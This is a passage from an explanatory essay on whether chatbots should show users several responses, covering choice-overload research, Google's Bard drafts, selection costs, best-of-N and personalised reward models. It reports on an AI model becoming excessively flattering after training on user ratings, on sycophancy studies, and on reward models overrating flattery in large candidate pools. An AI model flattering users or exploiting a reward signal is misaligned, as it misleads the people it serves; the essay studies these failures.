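Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The average effect was close to zero, but it varied a lot between experiments. In *Choice Overload* (2015), Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman analysed data from about 7,200 people and identified four conditions under which more options tend to hurt:

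- the options are complex or hard to compare
- the decision is difficult, for example because time is short
- people are unsure what they want
- people want to decide with little effort.

Three responses are a small set compared with those in this research, where even the "small" display often has about six options. But a jam takes seconds to taste, while a response can take a minute to read, and long texts are hard to compare. Many people also use chatbots to save effort.

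The third condition is awkward because users who are unsure what they want may learn the most from examples. A short label on each response, such as "brief and formal" or "longer, with memories", might help them see the difference before they read. The label would have to be accurate, and it would help little if the responses differed only in wording.

### What products have done

Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, gave users several responses from its public release in March 2023. Hsiao and Collins (2023) explained in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that users would often get a few drafts so they could pick the best starting point. Bard showed a main reply and a button that opened three drafts. Schoon wrote in *Google's next Bard update brings 'more variety' to drafts* that the other drafts often added little, except for recipes and similar topics.

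This is the problem of repeated samples from the previous section, and Google responded within a month. In an entry dated 21 April 2023 in its *Release Notes* (2026), Google announced drafts that were "more distinct from each other". The entry includes no figures on how often people opened the drafts, or on whether the change led them to choose a different one more often.

On 27 September 2023, Google announced that Bard would occasionally show two drafts side by side and ask which one the user preferred. Users could also state no preference or opt out. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* (2023) shows an early example and notes that people normally still had to click to see other drafts. Google said it showed the pairs to collect feedback that would improve Bard, so they are weak evidence of whether it thought users benefited from having a choice.

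It is unclear whether Google has since withdrawn drafts. Its release notes up to 29 July 2026 do not announce a withdrawal or give a reason for one. An undated Google help page, *Use Gemini Apps*, still explains how to view other drafts for some prompts, but it may be out of date. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes a different arrangement, in which the user asks for a new response and switches between versions with arrows. This requires no extra effort from users unless they are dissatisfied with the first response.

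Google has also added many ways to adjust a single response. In July 2023 it introduced buttons that make a response simpler, longer, shorter, more professional or more casual. From November 2024, subscribers could ask Gemini to remember their interests and preferences, and in January 2026 Google began to let some users connect Gmail, Photos and other apps for more personal answers. Deep Think, released in August 2025 for hard problems, follows several lines of thought in parallel before it responds. These features reduce the need for users to compare complete texts, though Google's announcements don't present them as a replacement for drafts.

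Products more often return several results when users can compare them quickly. People can compare Midjourney's images at a glance, for example. When Google added image generation to Bard in February 2024, it told users to click for more options and download the ones they liked. In June 2025, OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex an option to produce several solutions to one task, so that the programmer could pick the best one. Reading several programs is slow, but tests can quickly rule out some of them.

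### Do users pick the better response?

On matters of taste, the response a user picks is usually the better one for that user. Even then, people can later regret their choice. A novelist may prefer the response that praises a weak chapter, although the one that criticises it would be more useful.

OpenAI ran into this problem with single responses in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the addition had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

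Experiments suggest the same thing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had about 1,600 people read or discuss responses to personal conflicts. Those who got a flattering response became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the response higher in quality and trusted the model more. Each person got only one kind of response, so the results don't show which they would have picked from a pair. Seeing a critical response beside the flattering one might have made some people reconsider, but the ratings suggest many would have chosen the flattering one.

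Factual questions raise a different difficulty, since people often ask them because they don't know the answer. Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer, even when the answer was no more likely to be right. If users choose whichever of two answers they feel more confident in, they will tend to favor the longer one, whether or not it is right.

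In the mathematics lessons of a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, participants met two simulated fellow students, both based on GPT-5.2. One understood the concepts but made arithmetic errors, and the other calculated correctly but misunderstood the concepts. Although participants knew about both weaknesses in advance, they judged the student who made arithmetic errors more harshly on nearly every quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors are easier to spot than misunderstood concepts.

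Seeing wrong answers did not seem to hurt participants' learning. On a later test without help, people who had worked with a tutor and the two students got about 65% right, compared with 59% for those who had only the tutor, though this difference could be due to chance. But the tutor pointed out the errors, and an ordinary list of responses would not include these corrections.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the user's judgement. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time, and the user sees two independent answers. Both are right 64% of the time, and exactly one is right 32% of the time. If c is now the chance that the user picks the correct answer when only one is right, they end up with a correct answer

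0.64 + 0.32 × c

of the time. This comes to 86% if c is 70%, but only 77% if c is 40%, which is worse than seeing one answer. The second answer helps only if users pick the correct one more than half the time when the two disagree. Flattery and misplaced confidence could push them below that.

In practice, answers from one model are not independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Swoopes and colleagues used a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 responses in their example begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. Two of those eight end with Clarissa. A careful reader could work out the answer from the contradictions, but someone who trusted the most common opening line would get it wrong. Current models rarely fail on puzzles this easy, but they can still repeat mistakes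 on harder questions, where users are less able to check the reasoning.

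## Third disagreement: computing cost and automatic selection

Extra responses cost the developer money and take up the user's time. A language model first reads the whole prompt in one pass and stores the results in memory, then writes the response token by token. If the software draws k responses to one prompt, they can all start from the same stored results, so the model reads the prompt only once. The number of output tokens still grows in proportion to k.

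Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token prompt costs 0.8 cents and a 400-token response, or about 300 words, costs 1.6 cents. A request for one response therefore costs 2.4 cents, including the prompt. Five responses cost 8.8 cents if the customer pays for the prompt once, and 12 cents if they send five separate requests at full price.

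Sharing the prompt saves more in a long conversation. If the prompt has 20,000 tokens, one response costs 17.6 cents, and five cost 24 cents if they share the prompt or 88 cents if requested separately. Five separate requests can cost about 26 cents instead of 88, before any charge for storing the prompt, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reuse a prompt its servers have already processed.

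The choice of model can affect cost as much as k does. In OpenAI's price list for GPT-6, the generation before GPT-6.2, every token costs five times as much with Astra as with the smaller Sol. A developer could therefore buy five separate responses from Sol for the price of one from Astra.

Generating the responses in parallel adds little delay. The hardware spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each fetch to add one token to several responses at once. The full set takes as long as its longest response, which is a little longer than a typical response would take. On a busy server, the extra responses still take up capacity that could have served other users.

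### Five samples or one long list

A list of five answers contains about as many answer tokens as five separate samples, but the model has to write them in sequence. However, a list can save reasoning tokens, which many current models produce in large numbers before they answer and which providers normally bill as output. The model reasons from scratch for each separate sample but can reason just once for a whole list. This probably explains most of the savings that Puri and colleagues found with Multi-Answer RL.

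The table compares the two methods for five answers of 400 tokens each, at the prices above. It leaves out the prompt and assumes the model writes 100 tokens per second.

| Reasoning | Method | Output tokens | Cost | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parallel samples | 2,000 | $0.08 | 4 s |
| None | One list | 2,000 | $0.08 | 20 s |
| 2,000 tokens | Parallel samples | 12,000 | $0.48 | 24 s |
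| 2,000 tokens | One list | 4,000 | $0.16 | 40 s |

With both methods, the first answer is ready after 4 seconds without reasoning and 24 seconds with it. Someone who reads the answers in order will hardly notice that the model is still writing the others, since each answer takes over a minute to read. The delay matters more if a second model has to compare all five answers before the user sees anything.

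Anthropic also sells a fast mode at twice the price and up to 2.5 times the speed. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a list in fast mode would take as little as 16 seconds and cost $0.32, so it could be faster and cheaper than parallel samples at the normal speed. This advantage shrinks if the model has to reason longer to plan five different answers. Without reasoning, parallel samples are better, because even in fast mode the list takes at least 8 seconds and costs twice as much.

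### Letting a second model choose

A developer can have a second model pick one response so users don't have to read several. The usual method is best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model scores N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Larger pools make it more likely that the reward model's errors affect the choice. Suppose one response in 50 contains flattery that the reward model badly overrates. A user who gets a single random response sees such flattery 2% of the time. With 50 candidates, at least one contains it 64% of the time, and the reward model then picks it. Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies in which the estimated reward kept rising with the number of candidates while the true quality of the chosen response could fall.

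Their own method, Best-of-Nash, compares every pair of candidates and samples one from the equilibrium. With 64 candidates, the largest pool they report, the preference model must compare 2,016 pairs. Generating 64 responses of 400 tokens would cost about a dollar at Fable's prices, although Hosseini and colleagues used much cheaper models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

They also tried a variant, Nash Mirror Descent, that approximates the equilibrium. It starts with equal probabilities for all candidates, repeatedly shifts probability towards those that beat the current mixture, and averages the mixtures from all rounds. This needs as many comparisons, but the amount of calculation afterwards grows much more slowly with the size of the pool.

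The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses beat the reference answers in three datasets, with ties counted as half a win. Another language model judged the responses to 100 prompts from each dataset.

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

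These are large gains for a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With enough candidates, a rival can beat Best-of-Nash in at most

1/2 + 1.5 × ε × C

of comparisons, where ε is the typical error in the preference model's probabilities and C is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response. If the model can write ten equally likely responses and ε is 0.02, the limit is 80%. For a real language model, C is astronomically large, so the formula rules out nothing. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can improve on the product of ε and C by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

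Like best-of-N, both methods are designed to satisfy the population as a whole, so users with minority tastes gain little from the discarded candidates. To help them, the selector has to predict what each user wants.

### How accurate a selector must be

Suppose the model generates a set of k responses that wins against any single rival with probability k/(k + 1), the guarantee from the earlier sections. A selector then picks one response for the user. It finds the winning response with probability q, independently of whether the set wins, and any other pick loses. The response the user sees therefore wins with probability

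q × k/(k + 1)

NLHF guarantees one half with a single draw and no selector. The selected response has a better guarantee only if

q > (k + 1)/(2k)

| k | Accuracy needed | Accuracy of a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% |

As the set grows, the accuracy required of the selector falls slowly towards 50%, while the accuracy of a random pick falls towards zero. The selector can therefore make more mistakes with a larger set, but its task is also harder.

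The table's assumptions are pessimistic, because a user's second choice from the set may also beat the rival. In the 60/40 population, suppose the set contains one A and one B, and the selector picks the user's favourite with probability c. If ties count as half a win, the selected response wins 0.2 + 0.5c of comparisons against A, the stronger of the two possible rivals. It therefore beats NLHF's guarantee once c exceeds 60%, well below the 75% in the table.

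A selector that always picks A is right for 60% of these users and wins exactly half of the comparisons with A, the same as a policy that returns A every time. A selector's accuracy therefore means little until we know how accurate it would be without any information about the individual user.

The calculation also compares guaranteed win rates, which hold even against the rival that is hardest to beat. NLHF wins more than half of its comparisons with many rivals, and a set can win more than k/(k + 1), so the break-even point in a real product could be higher or lower than in the table.

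### How well models predict one person's choice

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from two collections of human choices. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from several models. Ryan and colleagues kept response pairs on which five judge models strongly disagreed, so the benchmark should be harder than a random sample of requests.

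The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), trained at Alibaba, achieves the best results here. It reads some of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, and scores both responses against those criteria. It can also repeat this 16 times, add eight evaluations based on similar users, and combine the scores. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

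| Selector | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model with no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Reward model trained on everyone's choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

With 24 evaluations, P-GenRM passes the 75% threshold for two responses on Chatbot Arena by less than the standard error of 1.7 points, and it falls short on PRISM. Most of its lead over random guessing comes from tastes that people share, since the reward model in the second row achieves most of that lead without any information about the individual user. A developer could train a single-response model on those shared tastes, without needing a selector.

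Ryan and colleagues found even smaller gains from personal information. Adding descriptions of users to their trained reward models raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points and sometimes lowered it. One reason may be that the typical Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark had made only seven choices. When the researchers prompted a 70-billion-parameter model with 2 to 15 of a user's choices, each additional choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. A company with hundreds of choices from each regular user might do much better, though the gains would eventually have to level off.

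Selecting difficult pairs doesn't seem to explain all of the low accuracy on PRISM. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on PRISM without that selection step and tested it on 278 people whose choices were not in the training data. The model predicted 64.0% of their choices, about the same share as the general reward model in the table.

These figures are for pairs, and finding the favourite among four responses is harder. If a selector is right in 75% of pairs and its errors are independent, it ranks the user's favourite above all three others only 42% of the time. Errors are probably correlated in practice, which would raise this figure somewhat.

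Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this directly with four options in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models and rank the conversations. GPT-4o then read the same conversations, along with each person's demographic details and their own description of their values and what they wanted from AI. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick and the 62.5% that the break-even formula requires. A set that wins 80% of comparisons would win only 32% after selection at this accuracy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

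People report their preferences too inconsistently for a selector to predict them very accurately. Participants also rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and their highest-rated conversation was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. With a selector of that accuracy, the guarantee for four responses would be 55%, just above NLHF's. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from conversations that people liked about equally, where a wrong pick does little harm.

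Kirk and colleagues also tested whether personal data improves the responses themselves. Participants saw one response from each of four models. They preferred the model fine-tuned on their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials and the one fine-tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%. They chose the model with their profile in its prompt in only 17.7% of trials, less often than the unmodified model, largely because the model with the profile gave shorter responses.

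A selector chooses much more accurately when it knows the user's criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses written by Gemini 3 Flash. In each pair, one response meets a particular user's criteria and the other was written to avoid them. Without those criteria or the user's history, the best judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 75.9% accuracy on one of three groups of topics but may have had an advantage on its own texts. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy across the families of judges tested, while a model trained to turn the history into likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score. With the real criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. Working out what the user wants is therefore the difficult part, although real choices are less clear-cut than these artificial pairs.

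### What the selector adds to the bill

A reward model has to read every candidate, which can take a lot of computation. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that scoring a pool with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating it. Their generator had only 7 billion parameters, so the same reward model would add proportionally much less computation to a large commercial model.

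They replaced the reward model with a network of 1 to 30 million parameters. The network reuses numbers the generator computed while reading the request and the user's history and writing each candidate, so no second model has to read the text. This made scoring about 10,000 times faster. On nine datasets, the small network also picked better candidates than four general reward models did, though a large reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better still. The method needs access to the generator's internal computations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

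"Better" here means sharing more word sequences with a text the user wrote. By that measure, the best candidate in the pool kept improving as the pool grew, while the candidates chosen by the general reward models soon stopped improving. Ma and colleagues conclude that the generator already writes well-personalised responses and that selection is the bottleneck. Some of the best candidate's improvement must be luck, however, because a larger pool will contain a closer match in wording even if no candidate suits the user better.

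### Asking the user a few questions

A selector can also learn what the user wants by asking. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, developed a method called UserAlign that searches a pool of responses by showing the user two at a time:

1. The generator fills a pool with 20 texts or 40 images. Half are ordinary samples at a high temperature. For the other half, the generator thinks of different interests people might have and writes or draws something for each.
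2. A separate network converts each response into a list of numeric features. UserAlign assumes that the user's liking for a response is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.
3. The user sees the response that currently looks best beside the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that are still possible.
4. The user's choice rules out all weights that contradict it. The process repeats until no other response could be better by more than a small margin.

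UserAlign needs few questions because it assumes users answer without mistakes, so one mistaken answer can make it discard the user's real favourite. A version that allows for mistakes is formally guaranteed to find a nearly optimal response, but it needs many more questions.

Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people, who answered a fixed number of questions about food suggestions or images, such as concept art for a video game hero. They then compared the selected response with the generator's default one. The table shows how often participants preferred the selected response when they followed their own tastes.

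| Task | Questions | UserAlign | Randomly chosen questions | Random response from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Other participants played a character described to them, and UserAlign reached about 90% for this group with the larger number of questions. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so for people following their own tastes, choosing questions carefully made a visible difference only for food.

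The experiment doesn't show how often UserAlign found a person's favourite in the pool, because it compared the final choice only with the default response. It also had no group that simply saw several responses together. A rough calculation suggests that showing several together would have been a strong alternative to UserAlign. If a random food suggestion beats the default 43.8% of the time, then under the Plackett–Luce formula the best of five will beat it about 80% of the time. UserAlign achieved nearly the same rate after five questions, in which a user may have to read up to ten suggestions.

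UserAlign starts afresh with each request, so its questions are less worthwhile than they would be if the answers helped with later requests. But people may object less to being asked about their tastes than to having a system infer them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study scored the acceptability of personalisation based on ratings and stated preferences at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that use sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits.
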